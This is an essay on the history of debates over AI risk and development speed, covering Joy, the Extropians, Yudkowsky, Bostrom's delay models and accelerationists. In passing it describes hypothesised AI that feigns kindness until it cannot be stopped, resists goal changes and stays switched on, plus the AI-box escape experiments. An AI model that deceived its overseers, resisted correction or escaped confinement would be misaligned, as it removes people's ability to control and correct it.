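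Holbrook and Briggle suspect that people often choose a policy first and then cite whichever principle supports it. When deciding whether to drill for gas, an environmentalist may consider pollution the worst outcome, while an investor may consider lost profit the worst, so both could call themselves cautious and reach opposite conclusions. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking but proactionary about wind and solar power. Holbrook and Briggle also think the two principles differ only in degree, since More does not want anyone to act in total ignorance. They found the precautionary principle in official European policy but did not find the proactionary principle in any official policy.

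### What a year's delay would cost

Max More never estimated how many deaths delay would cause. About 62 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would save everyone alive when it arrived, and that a failure would kill everyone. A year's delay would then cause the deaths of about 0.76 percent of the people alive now.

Suppose also that launching the machine today carries a 10 percent risk of extinction.

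| Choice | Risk of extinction | Expected survivors among people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10% | 7.380 billion |
| Wait a year and reduce the risk slightly | 9.5% | 7.365 billion |
| Wait a year and reduce the risk more | 9% | 7.406 billion |

Waiting saves more of these people only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller when the risk is higher. If the risk after a year would still be 50 percent, about 0.4 points is enough, because half of those who died while waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

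This simple model leaves out many factors, some of which favour haste. During a delay, people face other dangers, such as war or an engineered plague, which a friendly superintelligence might prevent. The people alive now will also grow older, so a larger share of them will die with each further year of delay.

Other considerations that the model omits favour waiting. Even a friendly superintelligence might fail to stop ageing, or might at first save only people who could pay. Medical researchers might defeat ageing without its help. An AI that served a few cruel rulers might leave everyone else alive but worse off than dead. The model also gives no weight to people born later and leaves out whether people consent to the gamble.

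It also assumes that waiting makes the launch safer. If More was right that only responsible developers would hold back, the delay could lead to 62 million deaths and also increase the risk.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Long before these figures appeared, Nick Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) how many possible lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If people could live as minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

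Bostrom concludes from this seemingly overwhelming argument for haste that reducing existential risk should come before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If a settled future would last a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose 1 percent of it. That is as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of losing all of it. Bostrom therefore says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

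But for someone who counts only the people alive now, one percentage point is worth a delay of about 16 months in the simple model.

Bostrom's larger figure holds only if possible people count as much as actual ones. Philosophers who hold a "person-affecting" view deny this. They think our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist whatever we do, and that nobody suffers by never being born. Bostrom agreed in 2003 that people with this view would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, rather than simply put safety first.

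Bostrom added that there was perhaps at least a 1 percent chance that some people now alive would survive to enjoy the settled universe. They might live for billions of years, so even a small chance of surviving could outweigh almost everything else in their lives. This argument is closer to Pascal's than Joy's was, because it depends on a small chance of an enormous reward.

Transhumanists disagree about whom to count. Those who care most about people already alive, as More did when he wrote about the sick and the old, have a strong reason to hurry, while those who care equally about everyone who might ever live have a strong reason to wait. Expecting to die can also give people a reason to hurry. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish people who value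 their own survival should gamble more.

Whether to delay depends on how waiting would change the risk, as well as on values. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should wait if another year of research would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5, and someone who cares about the distant future should hurry if waiting would only let a more reckless developer build the technology first.

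Bostrom's conclusion is now much better known than the calculation that gave the essay its name. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now mostly use the phrase to mean the cost of extinction rather than the cost of delay. People who want to speed up AI treat the essay as the main obstacle. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* calls it the intellectual foundation for judging AI differently from other policy questions, such as housing or medicine.

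### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from early 2026, Bostrom considers only what would be best for people already alive, whom he had earlier set aside. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die without it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

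In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 7 in 10,000 people of that age die each year, and at that rate everyone would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years.

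That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that success would give people 1,400 years of life. If it gave them 60 years, compared with 40 without it, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 33 percent.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the machine safer. His formula gives the delay that maximises the expected number of years lived. The table applies it to several cases in which each year of research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk.

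| Initial risk | 1% removed a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays come when the danger is great and research reduces it at a modest pace. If research goes very quickly, people can soon stop waiting, and if it goes very slowly, waiting usually gains them too little.

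The formula overstates the deaths that a short delay would cause. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of them die every year, starting now. That would be about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die decades from now. If the initial risk is 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of it a year, using today's death rate in the formula raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the right answer is probably much closer to a decade than to 8 months.

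Bostrom also tests how other assumptions affect the timing. If people care less about the distant future, extra centuries of life are worth less to them and they should usually wait longer. The same is true if they are cautious about gambling with their lives, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, they should launch it sooner. A society should also launch it sooner if it gives priority to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait.

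He also thinks that safety research will go fastest once developers have a finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly until they have one and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This part of his advice does not depend on the exact death rate. Its weakness is that developers would have to stop when the reward for continuing was greatest, and they might not notice that the time to stop had come.

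Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause later when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into the armed forces. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He thinks the least risky pause is one that the leading developer takes while it is ahead, because it ends when a rival catches up, though that may be too soon.

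### Objections to the surgery

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had admired Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, was shocked by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build a superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

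This is a strong objection, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would lengthen his life on average. Bostrom's operation would also have eight billion patients, and no individual could refuse it. But a vote to wait would be imposed on people who disagreed too, and someone with a fatal disease who wanted to take the risk might die as a result.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made the related complaint that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He wrote that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he would not call the person-affecting view correct, all things considered, but that it might be part of a better view and so was worth studying separately. In the paper's preface, he says he had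 also planned to study the interests of future people, but left that for later work that "might never get done".

In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the share of humanity that dies, as well as for the chance that everyone dies. His simplest model would then justify building a machine that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost anyone would call that mass murder, so maximising average years of life cannot be the whole of ethics, even for someone who cares only about the living.

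Other critics questioned the options that Bostrom compares. One thought that a superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might reduce everyone else to permanent servitude, which would be worse than death. Another asked why he had not estimated the chance that biotechnology would defeat ageing first. Bostrom admits that this possibility matters a great deal. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, they might do better to wait 50 years for a superintelligence.

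Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy loosely, as a reason to speed up, and forget the qualifications. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although Bostrom had said that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. Clark did add that a pause at the very end might make sense.

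### The accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, the investor Buterin was answering, did base a policy on the deaths caused by delay. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He also called the precautionary principle deeply immoral and listed existential risk among the enemy's ideas. His "patron saints" include Kurzweil, Nietzsche and Pessimists Archive, the newsletter that had linked Kaczynski to people worried about AI.

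More criticized Joy for counting the lives that technology might take and neglecting those it might save. Andreessen makes the reverse mistake when he counts the deaths that delay might cause but not those it might prevent. If slowing AI by a year cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9, the delay would save more of the people now alive than it killed.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder wrote as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had started the computer chip company Extropic. The movement's founders claim that physics favours forms of life and intelligence that capture more energy, and that markets and technology continue this process. They want people to help it along instead of trying to direct it.

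Accelerationists share the early extropians' faith in markets, dislike of precaution and hope that intelligence will spread to the stars, but they have dropped much of the extropians' caution. Max More accepted fine-grained relinquishment, and his principle allows restrictions on harms that are likely and severe enough. The founders of e/acc also care less about extending individual lives, and wrote in 2022 that, unlike transhumanists, they had no particular allegiance to biological bodies. A future full of machines could satisfy them even if it didn't include the people who joined them hoping to escape death.

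Accelerationists gained political influence after 2023. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. That August, Andreessen's firm helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict rules on AI. In September 2026 Trump still refused to slow AI down, even after Amodei and Altman had called for the industry to pace itself.

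## How the dispute shaped AI safety

Amodei had known Joy's argument for 26 years when he called in September 2026 for the industry to pace itself. He says Joy's essay affected him deeply, although he rejected its remedy. His own account is unusually good evidence of influence. Most other links between the dispute of 2000 and later work on AI safety are harder to establish.

Joy influenced the field if people in it would have thought or acted differently had he never written. Documents rarely prove this. A citation shows only that an author knew a work, and may have been made to reject it. Membership and money are better evidence, since a researcher without a salary would probably have done something else. Influence is also likely when people in the same small circle take up an idea soon after one another. Resemblance alone proves very little. Butler feared the rule of machines in 1863, so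 later writers could clearly reach the same fear without Joy or Kaczynski.

### The Extropians read Joy

On 14 March 2000, before most of the Extropians had seen Joy's essay, a member of their mailing list called it "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it sad to see such views in Silicon Valley. Max More, who had not read it either, replied in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* that he and Joy both belonged to a private *Wired* email list that was starting to discuss the essay, and he offered to pass on questions. The two sides could therefore talk directly, although More later complained that his institute had not heard from Joy before publication.

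Ken Clements, another member, expected the essay to be a "watershed event", because a respected engineer was telling the public that these technologies were real. He thought Joy had missed the larger picture, in which species come and go and nobody controls the spread of technology, and he advised against panicking. Kaczynski also believed that nobody was in control.

In a press release on 18 May, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, More (2000) named Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More as allies and accused Joy of wanting to "give up our future". He did not mention that AI might be dangerous in itself, but he was more candid in a longer Extropy Institute essay. There he wrote that runaway superintelligence had received less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed to recede with every step forward. He said that transhumanists had discussed "unfriendly AI", but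 that "we must continue to address this issue".

More made this concession while answering Joy, so Joy probably prompted it. It is much less clear that the concession changed what anyone did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old member of the list, took up the problem soon afterwards, but he had come to it independently.

### Yudkowsky in a hurry

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced an essay that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. He saw no danger in haste because he assumed that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality", as he recalls in an essay at Read the Sequences. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, so he expected a greater mind to have better ethics. But intelligence also helps people get what they already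 want, without necessarily making them kinder.

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a childhood spent reading replies to people who feared nuclear power and predicted famine. He learned to distrust anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits. In 2008 he still thought this distrust was mostly sound, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in America prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000.

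Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnology. Some of his fellow technophiles thought defence would be easy and talked of unassailable walls of diamond. He answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that people could not even secure their computer networks. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. This may have been the debate in which Bostrom questioned Drexler's shields in August 1997. Either way, it took place more than a year before Joy's essay, and Yudkowsky does not mention Joy when he tells the story.

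After the discovery, he decided that people had to build AI quickly, before anyone could build nanotechnology. He later admitted that this was already his plan and that the discovery had only given him a new reason for it.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out how to carry out the decision. He wanted programmers to build a "seed AI", less intelligent than people at first, which would redesign itself and then use its added intelligence to do so again. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. Businesses would help develop the technology because it would make their software cheaper to write, and Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually fund an institute to lead the work. He said supporters should oppose laws against AI development and evade any that passed. If necessary, the project could move to Australia or China.

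He also thought the safest path depended on hardly anyone outside a technophile minority hearing about it, and called this "a pretty fragile situation". The plan would have decided the future of everyone alive without asking them. Häggström found the same fault in Bostrom's surgery analogy a quarter-century later.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Joy's essay, published four months earlier, probably did not prompt him, because he had begun planning such an institute in 1999.

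### His replies to Joy

Yudkowsky answered Joy more than once. In a February 2001 message, *Re: Bill Joy again*, he agreed that the threats were "more or less real" but called the remedies unworkable. He wrote that if aliens landed, Joy would scream and run around in circles, while the agents in the film *Men in Black* would ask them for their passports.

Yudkowsky made a proper argument that April in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, a reply to another list member, Eugene Leitl. Leitl had compared building powerful AI to letting children play Russian roulette. He wanted people to "hold the horses until we're ready" and did not care whether they called this relinquishment. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could eliminate existential risk, only make it as small as possible. He accused Joy of being so intolerant of the risk that he would choose a plan with a 1 percent chance of complete safety and a 99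 percent chance of a 60 percent risk over a plan with a definite 20 percent risk. Joy's plan would carry a total risk of 59.4 percent, nearly three times as much.

Yudkowsky is right given those numbers, but he assumed that relinquishment had almost no chance of success. The table shows what chance of success a ban needs to be the safer choice, if a successful ban removes the risk entirely.

| Risk if people go ahead | Risk if they try a ban and it fails | Chance of success the ban needs |
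|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% |
| 95% | 99% | 4% |

Someone who thinks going ahead is fairly safe will demand a very reliable ban, while someone who expects it to kill everyone should accept a ban that will probably fail. Yudkowsky later moved from the first view to the second, so his 2001 reasoning can support the conclusion he was then arguing against.

In the same year, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out how to design a benevolent mind. He argued that an AI's psychology would differ from a human's in ways that partly depended on its designers. In an early version that he circulated, the table of contents marked "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" with minus signs and "Selective support" with a plus. "Relinquishment" was Joy's name for his own proposal, so one of the first long works on what people now call alignment considered that proposal and rejected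 it.

The institute still held this position nine years later. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) cite Joy as someone who wanted to restrict AI worldwide. They answer that a treaty would be hard to enforce, because AI offers competitive advantages and could help to eradicate disease and reduce the danger of nuclear war. They prefer to build an AI whose good motives would survive as it rewrote itself. They argue that an AI with good aims should refuse to change them, just as Gandhi, who does not want people to die, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill.

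The illustration applies equally to a bad AI, which would refuse to become good. Yudkowsky and colleagues also warned that such an AI need not hate anybody, since it might have other uses for the energy that keeps people alive. They added that it might pretend to be kind until nobody could stop it. If so, its makers would have to get its motives right before it became powerful.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

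*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby) dates Yudkowsky's change of view to roughly 2000 to 2003. The change was slow because he kept finding reasons to carry on. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls finally understanding that he could do everything he was supposed to do and "Nature was still allowed to kill" him. A good argument for building the machine would not protect anyone if the machine was badly made. He decided he had to stop and say that he did not yet know how to build it.

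In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked in. He twice played an AI confined to a computer and exchanged typed messages with a volunteer determined not to release it. Both volunteers let him out. He never published the conversations, so nobody can judge how he did it, and two volunteers are a very small sample. The Spectator mentioned the experiment when it discussed his 2025 book with Soares, which argues that a superintelligence would have many other ways to escape.

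The computer scientist Shane Legg objected to the new plan in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who did the safety work first was unlikely to be the first to build one. He also thought that people who tried to solve the problem without a concrete design would miss important things. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness was not a part to add later, and that researchers would never see the problem clearly until they stopped thinking about their rivals. Another reader concluded from Legg's argument that "we're all doomed".

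Two years later Legg co-founded DeepMind, now one of the field's leading companies. His forecast has held up well, since powerful systems have arrived and nobody has a robust solution to alignment. But the forecast's accuracy does not make those systems safe. His argument is a small example of the competition Kaczynski described, in which anyone who slows down to be careful expects to be overtaken.

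Yudkowsky continued to doubt that a ban could work. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he could not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. By 2022 he expected AI to kill everyone unless something changed drastically. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke the rules. The treaty he and Soares later proposed amounts to relinquishment. He had come to think the alternative was hopeless because AI had advanced much faster than research on controlling it, and nothing suggests that Joy persuaded him.

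### Bostrom's paper of 2002

The best documentary link between Joy and the academic study of extinction is in the notes to *Existential Risks*, where Bostrom cites Joy's essay and thanks him for discussions. Bostrom also thanks Freitas, Hanson, Leslie and Brian Atkins, who had paid for the Singularity Institute to begin work. He cites Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI, and Yudkowsky had asked on the mailing list whether the paper was out yet.

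Joy seems to have done more to draw readers to Bostrom's paper than to shape its ideas. In his note on Joy, Bostrom says only that the controversy over Joy's article "also drew attention to some of these issues". In discussing what governments should do, he explains why bans don't stop everyone but doesn't name Joy. He relies more on Drexler for the dangers of nanotechnology and on Leslie for the general subject of extinction.

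Bostrom's main contribution was to turn a collection of separate fears into a subject that people could study. He divided existential disasters into four kinds:

| Kind | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster |
| Crunch | Humanity survives but can never develop further |
| Shriek | Posthumans arise, but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable |
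| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value |

In Bostrom's classification of existential risks, the plague that Joy feared would be a "bang", a sudden disaster that causes extinction. The competition that Bostrom feared would end in a "whimper", the gradual loss of what people value. Permanently giving up the technologies that Joy considered too dangerous might be a "crunch", in which humanity survives but never reaches its potential, so Joy's remedy could itself be one of the disasters.

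Bostrom also explained why people handle these dangers badly. People usually learn from their mistakes, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Every country also benefits from preventing extinction whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. He complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. He proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people who want to help humanity should maximise the chance of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Much of the later movement to reduce these risks follows from that rule.

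In 2002, Bostrom imagined that a laboratory had just built a general assembler, and that dangerous replicators would be much easier to make than a defence. He thought responsible countries should agree to limit and monitor the technology until a defence was ready, press other countries to join, and use force if persuasion failed. He wrote that going ahead without adequate regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression". Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, had therefore defended the pre-emptive enforcement of limits on a technology more than twenty years before Yudkowsky proposed striking data centres. The difference is that Bostrom's limits would end when the defence was ready.

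In *Endgame Philosophy* (2021), the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods call Bostrom's paper "foundational" but object that it sets the bar for an existential risk far too high. Global violence that leaves survivors falls into a lesser category. Bostrom did write that even the worst wars and epidemics are "mere ripples" for humanity as a whole, a chilling phrase, but he also said that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. A doctor who distinguishes fatal injuries from serious ones is not indifferent to the serious ones unless she then treats only the fatal ones.

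The 2002 paper covers badly programmed superintelligence in one paragraph, but Bostrom later devoted a whole book to the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which contradicts what Yudkowsky had believed as a teenager. He adds that machines with very different final goals would share certain intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial.

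### Donors, summits and DeepMind

The early institutions depended on a few rich people who shared their founders' hopes. Brian Atkins and his wife Sabine funded the start of the Singularity Institute. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to create Skype, later became two of its largest donors. Yudkowsky had hoped for roughly this kind of support in his plan.

In 2006 Kurzweil, Thiel and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit, a public conference that the institute ran for several years. Bostrom, Drexler and More spoke at the first one, at Stanford University, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted people to stop short of re-engineering themselves. Many of the people who had argued on a mailing list in 2000 continued the argument there in person.

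DeepMind's founders met their first important investor through the summit. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there in August 2010 and then went to a party at Thiel's house. According to the journalist Cade Metz, in *Genius Makers* (2021), Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, did not pitch the company right away but talked to Thiel, also a strong player, about why the bishop and the knight make chess so interesting. Thiel's firm invested soon afterwards, as did Tallinn. In 2011 Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. Much of Joy's essay had been about the same two dangers.

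The dispute also influenced OpenAI. Musk, Altman and others founded it in 2015, partly because they feared what Google, which had bought DeepMind, might do with superintelligence. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman enjoys provoking Yudkowsky and may have exaggerated, but as a co-founder he was in a position to know.

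Transhumanists who wanted to make superintelligence safe persuaded others that it could be built, and some of those others set out to build it. This awkward result is the best-documented influence that transhumanists have had on AI. Clements had remarked in 2000 that the most important information in any technical race is that the thing can be done.

### An older line of concern

Scientists worried about controlling intelligent machines long before the Extropian movement began. In 1951 Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and mentioned Butler's *Erewhon*. In 1960 Wiener warned about the purposes people give machines. Good described machines that design better machines in 1965, and said the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

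Good's argument reached the transhumanists largely through Vinge. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. A 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues also opens with Good. His work is therefore a source of transhumanist thinking as well as an alternative to it.

Stuart Russell's work owes less to the dispute. In the first edition of their AI textbook (1995), he and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell builds on Wiener's point. He proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it by watching what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let its owner switch it off, because she may know that it is about to do something she would hate. But by 2010 the textbook also discussed Yudkowsky's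 friendly AI, so the two lines of work had already begun to connect.

Many machine learning researchers came to safety through ordinary engineering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, uses the example of a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover its cameras so that it can't see any mess. Amodei and his colleagues said they could discuss such accidents without extreme scenarios. An engineer could work on these problems without knowing about the Extropians. But the work was not completely separate from the earlier dispute, since Amodei had read Joy, and his co-author Paul Christiano had taken part in the online discussions that grew up around Yudkowsky.

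Something like AI safety would probably exist today without the dispute of 2000, because engineers would have wanted to prevent accidents such as a robot breaking a vase. The field would probably have begun later and paid less attention to extinction.

### What AI safety took from each side

Critics of technology made human extinction respectable to discuss in public, and Joy did the most to bring it to a wide audience in 2000. But AI safety did not depend on them for the idea that technology could cause extinction. Yudkowsky encountered it among technophiles, and Drexler, whom both sides admired, had written about it in 1986. Joy's influence is clearest in Amodei's section on misuse, which borrows both his words and his fear of what individuals could do with powerful technology.

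AI safety's distrust of gradual, unplanned change resembles Kaczynski's more than it resembles anything in early transhumanism. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment repeat several steps of his argument without citing him, but they could have found similar ideas in Wiener or in economics, and his influence on them has not yet been established.

AI safety's debt to transhumanists is much better documented. They supplied the conviction that superintelligence is possible and could be enormously good, most of the early money, and several of the people. The field also got from them its preference for making superintelligence safe rather than forbidding it, which Yudkowsky and colleagues stated explicitly in reply to Joy. This preference and the hope of enormous benefits support each other. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing will try hard to find a safe way to build it, and may be slow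 to notice if there isn't one.

### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once helped lead Google's AI ethics research, and the philosopher Émile Torres regard this inheritance as harmful. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they treat seven movements as one family: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to bring about the Singularity, and cosmists want people to spread through space and merge with machines. Rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

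Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task. They trace the movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They consider pursuing such AI inherently unsafe because engineers cannot test a machine meant to do everything the way they can test a bridge for a known load. They also think that talk of utopia and extinction distracts from harm that companies already do, for example to badly paid workers and people affected by biased software.

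Some of their evidence is strong. The same donors and thinkers appear repeatedly in the history of the Singularity Institute and DeepMind. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper discusses "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people have more children, though he ranked this low and noted that measured intelligence had been rising. In 2023 he apologised for a 1990s email to the Extropians' list in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he completely repudiated the email.

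This shows that some founders held or tolerated ugly ideas, but not that a safety researcher in 2026 holds them, just as the eugenic beliefs of early statisticians do not discredit statistics. In 2023, James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected that the acronym works like a conspiracy theory and leaves out the socialists and feminists who have shared these hopes. Ozy Brennan complained in the magazine *Asterisk* that it lumps together people who disagree about almost everything that matters in the debate over AI.

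That complaint has become stronger with time. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down advanced AI development, and Andreessen wants them to leave it alone. A label that covers both men is no guide to someone's views on AI policy. Gebru and Torres can answer that both still look forward to a future transformed by superintelligence and disagree only about how to reach it. This is largely true of Yudkowsky, who opposes building superintelligence now but not forever. The New Statesman (2025) made a similar criticism in its review of his book, that he valued life mainly as "a means of keeping score". But the two men still disagree greatly if they disagree about whether to build superintelligence in the next ten years, especially if Yudkowsky is right about what it would do.

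Their point about testing does not depend on the history, and safety researchers should find it the hardest part of the critique to dismiss. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Many of those researchers would agree that nobody can yet certify a general system as safe.

### Where the transhumanists stand in 2026

Max More has changed his position the least. In *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress* (2023), he rejected the call for a pause much as he had rejected relinquishment. Kurzweil declined to sign that year's open letter calling for the pause. He thought its limit on models "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague, and warned that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind those who did not. He still expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with it afterwards.

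Bostrom left Oxford in 2024, when the university closed the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Deep Utopia*, published that year, he asks what people would do with their lives if superintelligence went well and solved their practical problems, the condition Kaczynski dreaded. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* put safety far ahead of speed, but he now recommends moving quickly toward superintelligence and pausing near the end.

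Yudkowsky has moved furthest in the other direction, along with his institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would put public policy and communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected that research to succeed in time without a halt to AI development. It now exists largely to argue for relinquishment, which it had once rated negatively.

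Most people who work on AI safety have not gone so far. Many of them work for the companies that build the most powerful models, which would make little sense if they thought alignment hopeless. But confidence that safety work can keep up has weakened at those companies too. In 2008, Legg argued that whoever puts safety first will not be first. Amodei now wants the industry to solve this problem by agreeing on a pace.
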